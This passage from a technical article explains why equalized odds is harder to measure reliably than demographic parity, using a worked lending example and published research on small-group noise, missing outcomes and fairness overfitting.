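Chance can therefore easily push a fair classifier's gap past a tolerance smaller than one step. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and group A's observed rates equal their true values. Group B's true positive rate is then within the tolerance only if the classifier approves exactly 9 of the 12 repayers, which happens in 26% of samples even though the classifier is fair. Its selection rate is within the tolerance if the classifier approves 11 to 16 of the group's 60 applicants, which happens in 64% of samples.

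Because a small group's rates move in steps, adding one person can also change the likely results abruptly. Briscoe and colleagues show this with US census data, in which their classifier predicted high incomes for about 23% of multiracial people. In a random sample of four of these people, the chance that at least a quarter get the positive prediction is 65%, because one person is enough. In a sample of five, it is 33%, because it takes two.

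They found this jaggedness strongest in measures that divide by the size of the whole group, such as the selection rate. This is compatible with the lender's example because their simulations fix the size of the group and let the number of positive outcomes vary. The true positive rate therefore has different denominators across samples, which smooths its distribution. An analyst with one sample has only one denominator for each rate, and the true positive rate moves in larger steps because its denominator is smaller.

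### Why fair classifiers show gaps

Sampling error can raise or lower a rate, so over many samples the signed difference between two groups averages to the true difference. The gap is the absolute value of that difference, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. If the true gap is zero, any error in the difference produces a positive gap.

When the errors are roughly normal and the true gap is zero, the average observed gap is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard error of the difference. For the lender that gives

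- selection rate: 0.80 × 0.056 = 0.045
- true positive rate: 0.80 × 0.129 = 0.103
- false positive rate: 0.80 × 0.045 = 0.036

The equalized odds gap is the larger of the last two, so its average is higher than the average of either. With standard errors s₁ and s₂, that average is 0.80 × √(s₁² + s₂²), or about 0.11. A classifier that is exactly fair by both criteria would therefore show, on average, a selection-rate gap of 0.045 and an equalized odds gap more than twice as large.

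Most of this comes from smaller cells, and the rest from taking the larger of two gaps. If p(1 − p) is the same for all three rates, the average equalized odds gap in a fair classifier is 1/√(b(1 − b)) times the average selection-rate gap, where b is the base rate. The factor is lowest at a base rate of 50%, where it is 2, and rises to 2.5 at 20% and 4.6 at 5%. Very accurate classifiers are still an exception. With balanced outcomes and a 1% error rate, the average equalized odds gap is less than half the selection-rate gap.

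The bias mainly makes fair or nearly fair classifiers look unfair. It shrinks as the true gap grows, because errors then rarely reverse the sign of the difference. If the standard error stayed at 0.129, a true gap of 0.10 would appear on average as 0.13, and a gap of 0.20 as 0.21.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the same bias in six measures that summarise differences across any number of groups. They prove it for several of these with Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is at least the absolute value of the average. For the variance of a rate across groups, they derive the exact size of the bias:

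expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

For the lender's two groups, the extra term is 5.3 times as large for the true positive rate as for the selection rate.

They then tested all six measures in simulations that divided 5,000 people equally among 5 to 150 groups. Every measure overestimated the true differences on average, and the error grew with the number of groups, partly because dividing a fixed number of people among more groups makes each group smaller. But the difference between the highest and lowest rate also grows when group size stays the same, since more groups give more chances for an extreme result. The next table shows the average of this difference for a fair classifier when every group has 60 people and 12 repayers, like the lender's group B.

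| Number of groups | Selection rate, highest minus lowest | True positive rate, highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Lum and colleagues warn about comparisons between attributes for this reason. If an analyst divides the same users into 15 age groups and 40 language groups of equal size, the measured disparity will tend to be larger for language even when the true differences are the same. Comparisons between criteria have the same problem. The lender's fair classifier has an average equalized odds gap of 0.11 and an average selection-rate gap of 0.045, so a difference of that size does not show that a classifier does worse on equalized odds.

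### Subtracting the noise

Based on the variance formula, one can correct the observed variance by subtracting the average squared standard error. In the earlier sample where the classifier approved 7 of group B's 12 repayers, the observed true positive gap was 0.17. After the correction, the variance corresponds to a gap of 0.08. If the classifier had approved 8, the corrected variance would be negative.

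Lum and colleagues replace negative values with zero, as statisticians often do. This avoids an impossible answer but brings back some upward bias, because the negative estimates no longer offset the positive ones.

An analyst also needs a margin of error for the corrected figure. The usual tool is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples, with replacement, from the original sample and recalculates the measure each time. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups averaging 50 people, calculated how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance, and found that the method fails badly here.

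| True rates | Group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all the groups had the same true rate, the ordinary intervals never contained the correct answer, zero. The reason is that the original sample already contains sampling error, and each bootstrap sample adds another round. For a true rate p and m people, the variance of a bootstrapped rate is

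2p(1 − p)/m − p(1 − p)/m²

This is almost twice the usual p(1 − p)/m, so subtracting the usual amount removes only about half of the noise. The "double-corrected" estimator subtracts the full amount, using the bootstrapped rate in place of p.

They also applied the method to a classifier trained on the Adult census data, comparing five racial groups, eight age groups and the 40 combinations of the two. The correction made an especially large difference for the true positive rate. Uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by race and by age, while the double-corrected intervals included zero. The true positive rate counts only people with high incomes, and a small group may have very few of them. The oldest age group, for example, made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. If a quarter of them had high incomes, only about four would count towards the group's true positive rate.

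After the correction, this test set of more than 14,000 people cannot establish that the true positive rates differ, but the classifier may still treat the groups unequally.

The correction also has a weakness in very small cells. When the classifier approves everyone or no one in a cell, the estimated standard error is zero and the formula subtracts nothing. With a true positive rate of 0.75, all 12 of group B's repayers would be approved in only 3% of samples, but in a cell of three people the observed rate would be 0 or 1 in 44% of samples. In a cell of one, the observed rate is always 0 or 1, so the correction does nothing where the noise is greatest. Lum and colleagues report that many combinations of race and ten-year age band in Adult contain only one person, but the smallest group in their coverage simulations had ten.

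Bootstrapping also fails when everyone in a cell was approved, because every resample gives the same rate and the interval has no width. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) more generally describes bootstrap intervals as unreliable in extremely small samples. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes how a test statistic that divides a gap by its estimated standard error grows without limit as that error approaches zero, so a few tiny groups can dominate the result.

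### Borrowing from other groups

Briscoe and colleagues propose another approach, cross-prior smoothing, which adds λ imaginary people to a small group and divides them among the four counts in the same proportions as people outside the group. With λ = 20 and group A as the reference, the lender would add three approved repayers, one rejected repayer, 1.6 approved defaulters and 14.4 rejected defaulters to group B. An empty cell would then have group A's rate instead of one half.

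Briscoe and colleagues tested this on ten groups from two sources: census income data and records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess defendants' risk of reoffending. They drew a million random samples from each group at every size from 5 to 150. In every experiment, smoothing brought the estimates closer to the rates in the full data, as measured by mean squared error, for all 15 measures. Estimates of the false positive rate improved least. Values of λ from 5 to 20 worked well, and values of 40 or more tended to do worse than a value of 10.

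Adding one to every count gave less consistent results. It increased the error for some measures but did better than cross-prior smoothing with λ = 10 for the true positive rate.

These errors are for each group's own rate, however, and a fairness criterion concerns the gap between groups. Smoothing towards other groups reduces the gap whether it is real or not. For any of the four counts as a share of the group, the bias is

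λ/(n + λ) × (reference share − true share)

With 60 people and λ = 20, smoothing removes a quarter of the difference. If the classifier really approved only half of group B's repayers, smoothing would reduce the average gap in true positive rates from 0.25 to 0.19.

The selection-rate gap also shrinks by a quarter, but the two gaps shrink equally only because the base rates are equal. If three of group B's 60 applicants would repay, the method would still add four imaginary repayers. The true positive gap would then shrink to 43% of its size, and the selection-rate gap to 75%. Smoothing can therefore understate a violation of equalized odds more than a violation of demographic parity.

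The method depends on the small group resembling the others. Briscoe and colleagues defend this assumption using Black defendants in the COMPAS data, which they present as a hard case. They show that other defendants' counts, as shares of the total, are closer to those of Black defendants than a uniform distribution is. But this is an easy case for equalized odds, because the gaps that smoothing could hide are already small. The reported shares imply true positive rates of about 21% for Black defendants and 19% for others, and false positive rates of about 9% and 7%. The groups differ mainly in their base rates, which are 42% and 31%.

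*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) pulls estimates for small groups towards broader averages, and can also use results from other organisations that run the same model. In a test on census data from 50 US states and territories, it halved the average error of the estimates for a typical state or territory. Khodak and colleagues caution that the estimates are biased towards less disparity and could make a model look fairer than it is, so analysts should also examine confidence intervals. The test measured overall error rates, which average over everyone in a group, so it did not show whether estimates of true positive rates would improve as much.

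Herlihy and colleagues estimated selection rates, false positive rates and false negative rates in their diabetes data. (The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate.) They fitted a regression across all 32 groups, with a penalty that moves the estimates from each group's own rate towards a common value. They found strong evidence that selection rates and false positive rates differed by race, age or gender, but none that false negative rates did. They concluded that the samples were too small to settle the question, and that the result was not evidence of equal performance. If an analyst published only the smoothed true positive rates, readers could mistake the lack of data for fairness.

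A cruder way to limit noise is to multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the data, so that small groups cannot trigger a violation by chance. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people whom fairness criteria should protect. With a tolerance of 0.01, any group that makes up less than 1% of the data has no protection, however badly the classifier performs on it. They also show that the weighting discourages data collection. If a model is 15% accurate on a group and 85% accurate overall, the weighted gap is 0.007 when the group makes up 1% of the data. If further data collection raises the share to 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.14 (they misprint it as 0.014), although the model is no less accurate on that group.

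## Why equalized odds needs known outcomes

Real lenders do not know whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid, although the example so far has assumed that they do. An analyst can calculate selection rates from only each applicant's group and the classifier's decision, which are available as soon as the classifier has run. True and false positive rates also require outcomes, so the analyst has to leave out anyone whose outcome is unknown.

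Suppose group B now has 600 applicants, with the same rates as before, and the lender knows the outcomes of a random 60 of them, 12 of whom repaid. The selection rate is estimated from all 600 applicants and has a standard error of 0.017. The true positive rate is still estimated from 12 people and has a standard error of 0.125. That is 7.3 times the selection rate's standard error, up from 2.3 times when the lender had 60 applicants and knew all their outcomes, because the extra 540 applicants improve only the estimate of the selection rate.

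### Why outcomes are missing

Some outcomes arrive late. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and by then its applicants may have changed.

Other outcomes take time and expertise to collect. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) reports that labelling a medical image takes 2 to 15 minutes, whereas crowdsourced workers can label two everyday images per second. Labelling one hospital discharge summary can take 10 minutes and often involves several experienced clinicians.

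Organisations may also observe outcomes only for the people they accept. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives the example of a university, which learns whether students get good grades only if it admits them. Even then, grades are an imperfect proxy for the ability the university wants to predict. Equalized odds based on grades compares students with the same grades, who may differ in ability.

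### When only accepted people have outcomes

Outcomes that arrive late or are expensive to collect mainly reduce the number of samples in each cell, provided that the people with known outcomes resemble everyone else. If outcomes are known only for people selected by an earlier decision, the estimated rates are also biased. Suppose the lender tests a new classifier on past applicants but knows the outcomes only of those its old rule accepted. The old rule accepted 80% of group A's repayers and 50% of group B's. The new classifier approves 75% of repayers in both groups.

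| Repayers | Number | Approved by the new classifier | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, accepted by the old rule | 160 | 136 | 0.85 |
| Group A, rejected by the old rule | 40 | 14 | 0.35 |
| Group A, total | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |
| Group B, accepted by the old rule | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |
| Group B, rejected by the old rule | 60 | 33 | 0.55 |
| Group B, total | 120 | 90 | 0.75 |

The analyst can calculate approval rates only for the repayers whom the old rule accepted, and finds a gap of 0.10 in favour of group B, although the true gap is zero. The old rule was stricter with group B, so the group B repayers it accepted were unusually strong applicants, and the new classifier approves nearly all of them. Leaving out the rejected applicants also halves the number of group B repayers in the calculation, which adds noise. A sample ten times as large would reduce this noise, but the measured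 gap would still be 0.10. The selection-rate gap has no such bias, because the new classifier can make a decision on every past applicant.

If the lender instead tests the rule that chose the borrowers, the result is meaningless because everyone with a known outcome was approved, which makes the true and false positive rates 100% in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the gap in true positive rates measured this way is always zero. They leave demographic parity out of their study because estimating it doesn't require outcomes.

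Valdrighi and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants have credit scores from 1 to 10, which rise after a repaid loan and fall after a default. Three learning algorithms designed to limit unfairness measured the gap in true positive rates on accepted applicants only, where it was always zero, so their fairness penalties had no effect. Their actual gaps averaged 0.30, 0.37 and 0.41, although the tolerance was 0.05. An algorithm that only maximised the lender's reward had a gap of 0.38. When the researchers gave the algorithm with the 0.37 gap access to every outcome, its gap fell to 0.05.

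Lenders often respond to missing outcomes with "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as estimating rejected applicants' outcomes or giving more weight to accepted applicants who resemble them. Valdrighi and colleagues' algorithm predicts the missing outcomes and encourages the lender to accept a wider range of people. It reduced the true gap to 0.03.

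The guarantee requires that anyone the lender might reject had some chance of acceptance earlier. A lender that has never approved applicants below a certain score has no evidence about whether they would repay. A mild violation of this condition did little harm in the simulation. A version that always rejected the least promising applicants had a gap of 0.05. The guarantee is also weaker for a small group, because the bound on prediction error shrinks only with the square root of the number of people accepted from that group.

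### Estimating rates from outcome probabilities

An analyst can include people with unknown outcomes by counting each as a fraction of a repayer. Someone with a 30% chance of repaying counts as 0.3. A group's true positive rate is then

(sum of repayment probabilities among approved people) / (sum of repayment probabilities among everyone)

In *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2019) use this identity to train classifiers for equal opportunity. They first use labelled data (people whose outcomes are known) to fit an outcome model, which predicts each person's probability of a positive outcome. They then apply the model to unlabelled people and choose a threshold for each group so that the estimated true positive rates match.

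One experiment tested the benefit of unlabelled data by keeping the outcomes for a tenth of each dataset and gradually adding people without outcomes. Adding up to two tenths of the data made no visible difference. With eight tenths added, the average gap in true positive rates fell from 0.07 to 0.05 on COMPAS and from 0.06 to 0.04 on Adult. The improvement was modest, since the standard deviations over 30 repetitions were 0.01 to 0.02.

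Chzhen and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero as the labelled and unlabelled datasets grow, assuming that the outcome model's average error approaches zero in every group. They give no general rate for how fast the gap shrinks, because that depends on how quickly the outcome model improves. Unlabelled data helps estimate the mix of applicants in group B, but estimating how often each kind of applicant repays requires labelled data.

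Sharma and colleagues work entirely with soft labels, the probabilities described earlier. They use one part of the sample to measure gaps and another to estimate each group's threshold, the probability of a positive outcome above which the classifier approves. To estimate a threshold to within a small error ε with probability 1 − δ, the second part needs about

- demographic parity: λ²·ln(4/δ)/(2ε²π⁴)
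- equal opportunity: 8λ²·ln(2/δ)/(ε²τ⁴q⁴)

Here π is the group's share of the population, q is the share of the population that belongs to the group and has positive outcomes, and λ is the weight on fairness. The equal opportunity threshold is a fraction, and τ is a lower limit on its denominator. For the lender's group B, π is 5.7% and q is 1.1%.

Suppose fairness requires raising group B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, and the lender wants to estimate the new threshold to within 0.05 with 95% probability. The worst-case bounds require about 10,900 applicants for demographic parity and 1.3 million for equal opportunity. If λ is known, ordinary standard errors suggest that about 270 applicants would be enough for demographic parity and 2,000 for equal opportunity.

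Sharma and colleagues estimated the lowest error rate that a classifier could achieve at each level of unfairness, using simulated data, the Adult dataset, and CIFAR-10H, a set of images labelled by many people. Over five runs, their estimates varied less than those of the other methods. Their estimates were also lower than the error rates of every competing method except one, which computes a different kind of lower limit and covers only demographic parity. The experiments did not compare how much data equalized odds and demographic parity need, and they did not cover equal false positive rates.

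Soft labels still require known outcomes. Each soft label in CIFAR-10H is an average of several people's labels, so it takes more work to collect than a single label. The soft labels for Adult came from a model trained on known outcomes. Sharma and colleagues' theorems assume that the soft labels are the true probabilities, which is least plausible for a group with few outcomes to learn from.

### When the outcome model is worst for the small group

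Suppose the lender's outcome model is accurate for group A but has learned little about group B. Of group B's 600 applicants, the classifier approves 138, including 90 repayers, and rejects 462, including 30 repayers. The model's predictions are correct for the approved applicants, but it predicts that 60 of the rejected ones would repay. The estimated true positive rate is then 90/150, or 0.60, while the actual rate is 90/120, or 0.75. The analyst would report a gap of 0.15 for a fair classifier. Having 6,000 applicants would shrink the margin of error but leave the estimate at 0.60.

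Valdrighi and colleagues derive the general formula for filling in rejected people's outcomes:

estimated true positive rate = true rate × (1 − rejection rate × average error among rejected people / estimated base rate)

In the example, the rejection rate is 0.77, the average error is 0.065 and the estimated base rate is 0.25, so the formula gives 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. The same prediction error therefore has a larger effect in a group that the lender rejects often or that has a low base rate.

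Ji and colleagues try to reduce such errors by adjusting the classifier's scores to match outcomes in each group. Their Bayesian model fits a three-parameter curve for each group and draws the parameters from a shared distribution, so the estimates for a small group also use data from larger ones. They state that the error in an estimated gap cannot exceed the sum of the two groups' average calibration errors. This bound holds for accuracy, the measure they use to explain the method, but not for true positive rates, which divide by the base rate. In the lender's example, the average calibration error is 0.05 in group B and zero in group A, but the estimated gap in true positive rates is off by 0.15.

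Gao and Gronsbell tested this method in simulations with 400 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled people. When the link between scores and outcomes differed by group in a way that the curves could not capture, the method substantially underestimated the gap in true positive rates. Its 95% intervals contained the correct value only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labelled people, they contained it less than 40% of the time, because they narrowed around the wrong value.

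The Infairness method fits a separate regression in each group to predict the missing outcomes. Each regression includes the classifier's score and decision, so its average predictions for approved and rejected people nearly match their average outcomes in the labelled sample. A small penalty term prevents an exact match. This makes the estimate correct in large samples even if the rest of the regression is wrong. The method assumes the labelled people are a random sample, so it does not solve the problem of lenders seeing outcomes only for accepted applicants.

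One audit used Infairness to test a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries, with 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. About 27% of patients were non-white, which suggests roughly 235 labelled patients in the smaller group. Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated gaps in true and false positive rates by at least 43.5%, which makes the margins of error about a quarter narrower, but neither gap was statistically significant.

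The lender would gain less. Among the 60 people in group B with known outcomes, the classifier rejects about 46, of whom about three would repay. Those three are the main evidence on how many repayers the classifier misses. If the regression uses only the classifier's decision, adding unlimited applicants with unknown outcomes would reduce the standard error of group B's true positive rate only from 0.125 to about 0.11. More informative predictors could help, but the lender would have to fit them to 12 repayers. Gao and Gronsbell found that when the smaller group had about 40 people with known outcomes, their intervals contained the true value less often than intended, as did intervals based on those people alone.

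*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement among several classifiers as further evidence about missing outcomes. With 20 to 100 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, the method reduced estimation error by a factor of 5.1 compared with labelled data alone. The estimates were of accuracy, calibration and how well scores ranked people, so the result may not carry over to true positive rates. The method also assumes that labelled and unlabelled people come from the same population.

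### When group membership is missing

Checking either criterion requires knowing which group each person belongs to. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) notes that lenders often lack this information and use estimated probabilities of group membership instead. One common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates race and ethnicity from a person's surname and neighbourhood.

Errors in these probabilities are harder to correct for in equalized odds than in demographic parity. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) shows that the bias in a group's true positive rate depends on the average error among approved people with positive outcomes and the average error among rejected people with positive outcomes. The bias in the selection rate depends on the errors among all approved and all rejected people, so an analyst can study it without knowing outcomes. Since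 the true errors are usually unknown, Wastvedt and colleagues recommend reporting results under a range of plausible errors.

In *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022) calculate the largest equalized odds gaps that could exist when no dataset records both group and outcome. For a chest X-ray classifier, a model that predicted patients' sex with 2.3% error was accurate enough to show that the gap in true positive rates between the sexes was at most about 0.10. After they adjusted the classifier, the upper bound was 0.06.

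Their method works only if few people are misclassified relative to the size of each cell. If the lender's predicted groups had roughly the same cells and rates as the true ones, the model could wrongly place at most three of the 1,060 applicants in group B for the method to work. A model with the X-ray model's error rates would misplace at least eight. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, prove that correcting a classifier with inaccurate group labels does not widen either equalized odds gap if two conditions hold. Labelling errors must be unrelated to the classifier's decisions among people with the same group and outcome, and the two groups' labelling error rates must sum to no more than one for each outcome. If either condition fails, the correction can make the classifier less fair.

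### Collecting more outcomes

A lender that records group membership can recruit more people from group B, but it cannot select the ones who will later repay. Suppose it wants outcomes for 120 repayers in group B, and each outcome takes ten minutes to collect.

| Who the lender follows up | People needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants at random | 10,600 | 1,767 |
| Group B applicants at random | 600 | 100 |
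| Future repayers in group B, if it could identify them | 120 | 20 |

A lender can make up for group B being small by recruiting more applicants from it, but repayment will still be rare among them. For demographic parity, the lender needs these extra applicants but doesn't need to follow up on whether they repay.

Existing methods for targeted data collection mostly target groups or locations. *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (2022) chooses which groups to sample based on the cost of their data and how it affects accuracy for other groups. *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (2024) minimizes the cost of survey contacts and door-to-door visits while keeping errors for each part of the population within a tolerance. Collecting more data is not always appropriate, and *Adaptive Sampling Strategies*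 gives data on people's encounters with the police as an example.

Analysts can sometimes select samples by outcome when the outcomes already exist. A hospital could find positive cases faster by reviewing more of the records that its classifier scores highly. The analyst would then have to weight the results to correct for the unequal sampling. But the cases that the classifier misses have low scores, so finding them would still require reviewing many records.

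A lender has no such records for the people it rejects. To learn about the repayers it turns away, it would have to lend to people it expects to default. About 6.5% of group B's rejected applicants would repay, so observing 12 of these repayers would take about 185 loans, of which about 173 would default.

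## Why a constraint met on training data fails on new people

So far, the lender has fixed its classifier before seeing the applicants on whom it measures the rates. But a lender that wants a fair classifier often gives a learning algorithm its applicants' data and asks for the most accurate classifier whose gap on those data is within a tolerance. The gap on the training data is a poor guide to the gap on new applicants, because the algorithm chose the classifier partly for its small gap on the training data. A classifier shows fairness overfitting when its gap is smaller on the training data than on new people from the same population.

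A search for small gaps can make an unfair classifier look fair. This error is the opposite of the upward bias in measured gaps, where sampling noise makes a fixed, fair classifier look unfair on average.

### Picking the luckiest of many candidates

Suppose every classifier the lender considers has a true approval rate of 75% for group A's repayers and 50% for group B's, a gap of 0.25. The tolerance is 0.05, and group A's observed rate equals its true rate. A classifier then passes only if it approves exactly nine of the 12 group B repayers in the training data, which has a probability of 220/4,096, or 5.4%.

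For comparison, suppose other candidates select 75% of everyone in group A and 50% of everyone in group B. The gap is again 0.25, but a candidate passes only if it selects between 42 and 48 of group B's 60 members, which has a probability of 0.13%. If the candidates' decisions are independent, the chance that at least one unfair candidate passes grows with the number of candidates as follows.

| Unfair candidates | True positive rate, 12 people | Selection rate, 60 people |
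|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 42% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | almost certain | 74% |

A candidate that passes is no fairer than the rest, because on new applicants it will also approve 50% of group B's repayers.

If the lender considers one fair candidate and 20 unfair ones, a candidate that passes is probably unfair. The fair candidate, with a true positive rate of 0.75 in both groups, passes in only 26% of samples, so an average of 0.26 fair candidates and 1.1 unfair ones pass. For selection rates in a group of 60, the averages are about 0.70 fair candidates and 0.03 unfair ones.

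Assuming independence exaggerates the effect. Real candidate scoring rules use the same features and agree about most applicants, so 1,000 slightly different rules offer far fewer than 1,000 separate chances to meet the constraint by luck. But algorithms that train neural networks or decision trees choose among vastly more than 1,000 candidates.

### Bounds that cover every candidate

An analyst who wants to rely on training data needs a margin of error that holds for all the candidates at once, including whichever one the algorithm picks. Statisticians call this uniform convergence. The simplest version applies Hoeffding's inequality to each of K candidates and adds up the probabilities of failure. With probability 1 − δ, every candidate's observed rate is then within this margin of its true rate:

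margin = √(ln(2K/δ)/(2m))

At 95% confidence, the margins for group B are

| Candidates | Selection rate, 60 people | True positive rate, 12 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

In this bound, K appears inside a logarithm, so searching a thousand times as many candidates less than doubles the margin. K scales both columns by the same factor, so the second margin is always √5, or about 2.2, times the first. The absolute difference between the criteria still grows with K.

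Most families of classifiers are infinite, so K can't be used. The usual substitute is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures a family's flexibility as the largest number of people for whom it can produce every possible pattern of approvals and rejections. Cut-offs on a single credit score have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off can approve the lower-scoring of two applicants and reject the other. Linear rules, which approve people when a weighted sum of their features is high enough, have a VC dimension equal to the number of features plus one. For a family with VC dimension d, the margin is roughly proportional to √(d/m).

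A linear rule with 11 features can approve any nine of group B's 12 repayers and reject the other three, barring exact coincidences in their features. To choose freely among all 60 members of group B, it would need 59 features. The algorithm also has to fit everyone else, but it doesn't need a very flexible family of rules to reach a target approval count among 12 people.

### Allowances for sampling error

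Agarwal and colleagues build a margin of this kind into training. Their constraints set each group's rate equal to the rate for everyone or, for equalized odds, for everyone with the same outcome. They replace each equality with two inequalities, one for each direction, and loosen them to allow for sampling error. The lender has four inequalities for demographic parity and eight for equalized odds. For most common families of classifiers, the allowances are

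- demographic parity: C′ × (1/√(people in the group) + 1/√(everyone))
- equalized odds: C′ × (1/√(people in the cell) + 1/√(everyone with that outcome))

C′ depends on the confidence required and on the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its best classifier can match random labels.

The allowance keeps sampling noise from ruling out the most accurate fair classifier, but it also admits unfair ones. For group B, the allowance is 0.16 × C′ for the selection rate and 0.36 × C′ for the true positive rate. The theorem requires C′ to be at least about 3.7 for 95% confidence, even for the simplest family, so the allowances are at least 0.59 and 1.35. Two rates can't differ by more than 1, so every classifier meets the true positive rate constraint, and the selection rate constraint excludes very few.

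With larger samples, the allowances give a useful guarantee. If the tolerance is zero, the trained classifier's error is within a multiple of 1/√n of the best fair classifier's, where n is the size of the whole sample. For each selection rate, the remaining violation of demographic parity is at most a multiple of 1/√(people in the group). The bound for equalized odds has the same form but uses the number of people in the cell. For the lender, the error bound therefore depends on 1,060 people, the demographic parity bound on 60 and the equalized odds bound on 12.

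The training method solves a series of ordinary classification problems. Between rounds, it changes the training loss for approving people in any group or cell whose rate is off target. The main part of this change is a penalty divided by the group's or cell's share of the data. This division multiplies the penalty by 18 for a member of group B under demographic parity, and by 88 for one of the group's repayers under equalized odds. The same penalty therefore changes the loss about five times as much for each repayer, so the resulting classifier can depend heavily on which twelve repayers are in the sample.

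Equalized odds has twice as many constraints as demographic parity, but this matters much less. The bound on the number of training rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints, so with two groups it is only 37% higher for equalized odds.

In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used the same allowance, between 0.001 and 0.1, for every constraint in a run, regardless of cell size. A developer who does the same gives a cell of 12 people no more room for sampling error than a cell of 800.

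### How a larger family can hide a larger gap

The bounds so far limit how large the overfitting can be but don't show that it happens. Woodworth and colleagues prove that it can happen, using an example in which every candidate copies one feature.

In the lender's terms, one candidate is fair because it misjudges each applicant with probability α, regardless of group or outcome. The other candidates misjudge only group B's repayers, rejecting each with probability α. They have a true positive gap of α but are far more accurate overall. If α is 0.25, the fair candidate misjudges 25% of applicants and the others misjudge 0.3%.

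The lender selects the candidate with the fewest training errors among those whose equalized odds gap on the sample is within the tolerance. An unfair candidate that approves all 12 repayers makes no errors on the sample, so it has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups, which satisfies the constraint at any tolerance. Each unfair candidate has only a 3% chance of approving all 12, but with 100 such candidates, the chance that at least one does is 96%. The fair candidate could match it only by making no errors on 1,060 applicants.

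As the number of candidates grows, so does the gap that one of them can hide. With 10 unfair candidates, there is an even chance that at least one approves all twelve repayers when α is 0.20. With 1,000, this is true when α is 0.45. Woodworth and colleagues' general result is that, in examples of this kind, the chosen classifier has at least an even chance of having a population gap of

3·ln((K − 1)/5)/(4m)

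or more, where K is the number of candidates and m is the expected size of the smallest cell. With 1,001 candidates and m = 12, this is 0.33.

The same construction works for demographic parity if everyone's outcome is positive. Each group is then a single cell, and its selection rate is its true positive rate. With a group of 60 and 1,000 unfair candidates, there is an even chance that at least one candidate meets the constraint on the training data despite a true gap of 0.11. Training under demographic parity can overfit too, but the size of the gap it can miss depends on the size of the group.

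Woodworth and colleagues also prove an upper bound for this kind of training: the excess gap is at most a multiple of √(d/m). They regard the example as evidence that this bound depends on the right quantities, and it does confirm that the flexibility of the family and the size of the smallest cell both matter. But the gap in the example shrinks in proportion to 1/m, while the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. Doubling the smallest cell would halve the gap in the example but reduce the bound by only 29%. The example therefore leaves open whether overfitting can shrink as slowly as the bound allows.

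### Training on one half of the data and correcting on the other

To solve this, Woodworth and colleagues split the data in two. They use one half to train a classifier under a constraint on the sample gap, as before, and the other half to correct its decisions. The correction can depend only on a person's group and the first classifier's decision, so it is completely described by four probabilities, which are the chances of approval in each group for people the first classifier approved and for people it rejected.

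Because the correction sets only four numbers, it has little room to fit chance patterns, however flexible the original family was. The gap after correction is at most a multiple of √(1/m) that does not depend on d. The accuracy guarantee now depends on d instead, as the table shows (leaving out constants and the confidence level).

| Procedure | Excess error | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained training only | √(d/n) | √(d/m) |
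| Constrained training, then correction | √(d/m) | √(1/m) |

The correction removes the first classifier's remaining gap but reduces accuracy. Woodworth and colleagues prove that eliminating a gap of α raises the error rate by at most α. The first classifier's gap can be as large as √(d/m), and so can the extra error, which means a small cell limits accuracy as well as fairness.

The constraint in the first half is still necessary. Suppose group membership alone predicts repayment correctly 95% of the time and another feature does so 90% of the time. If the lender trains on both without the constraint, the most accurate classifier uses only group membership. The correction cannot recover the other feature, because it uses only the group and the decision. To equalize the rates, it has to ignore the group and the decision, which leaves it right half the time if half of all applicants repay.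 A classifier that used only the other feature could have been fair and right 90% of the time.

The split would leave the lender with about six of group B's repayers in each half. The proof requires an expected 81 people in the smallest cell of the full sample at δ = 0.05, so the theorem does not apply to the lender. The first step is also computationally intractable for almost every useful family of classifiers, so developers can only approximate it.

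The same procedure could work for demographic parity, with group sizes in place of cell sizes. The lender could then check the corrected selection rates on applicants whose outcomes it doesn't know, but it would still need some outcomes to find the most accurate correction.

### How much one person can change the gap

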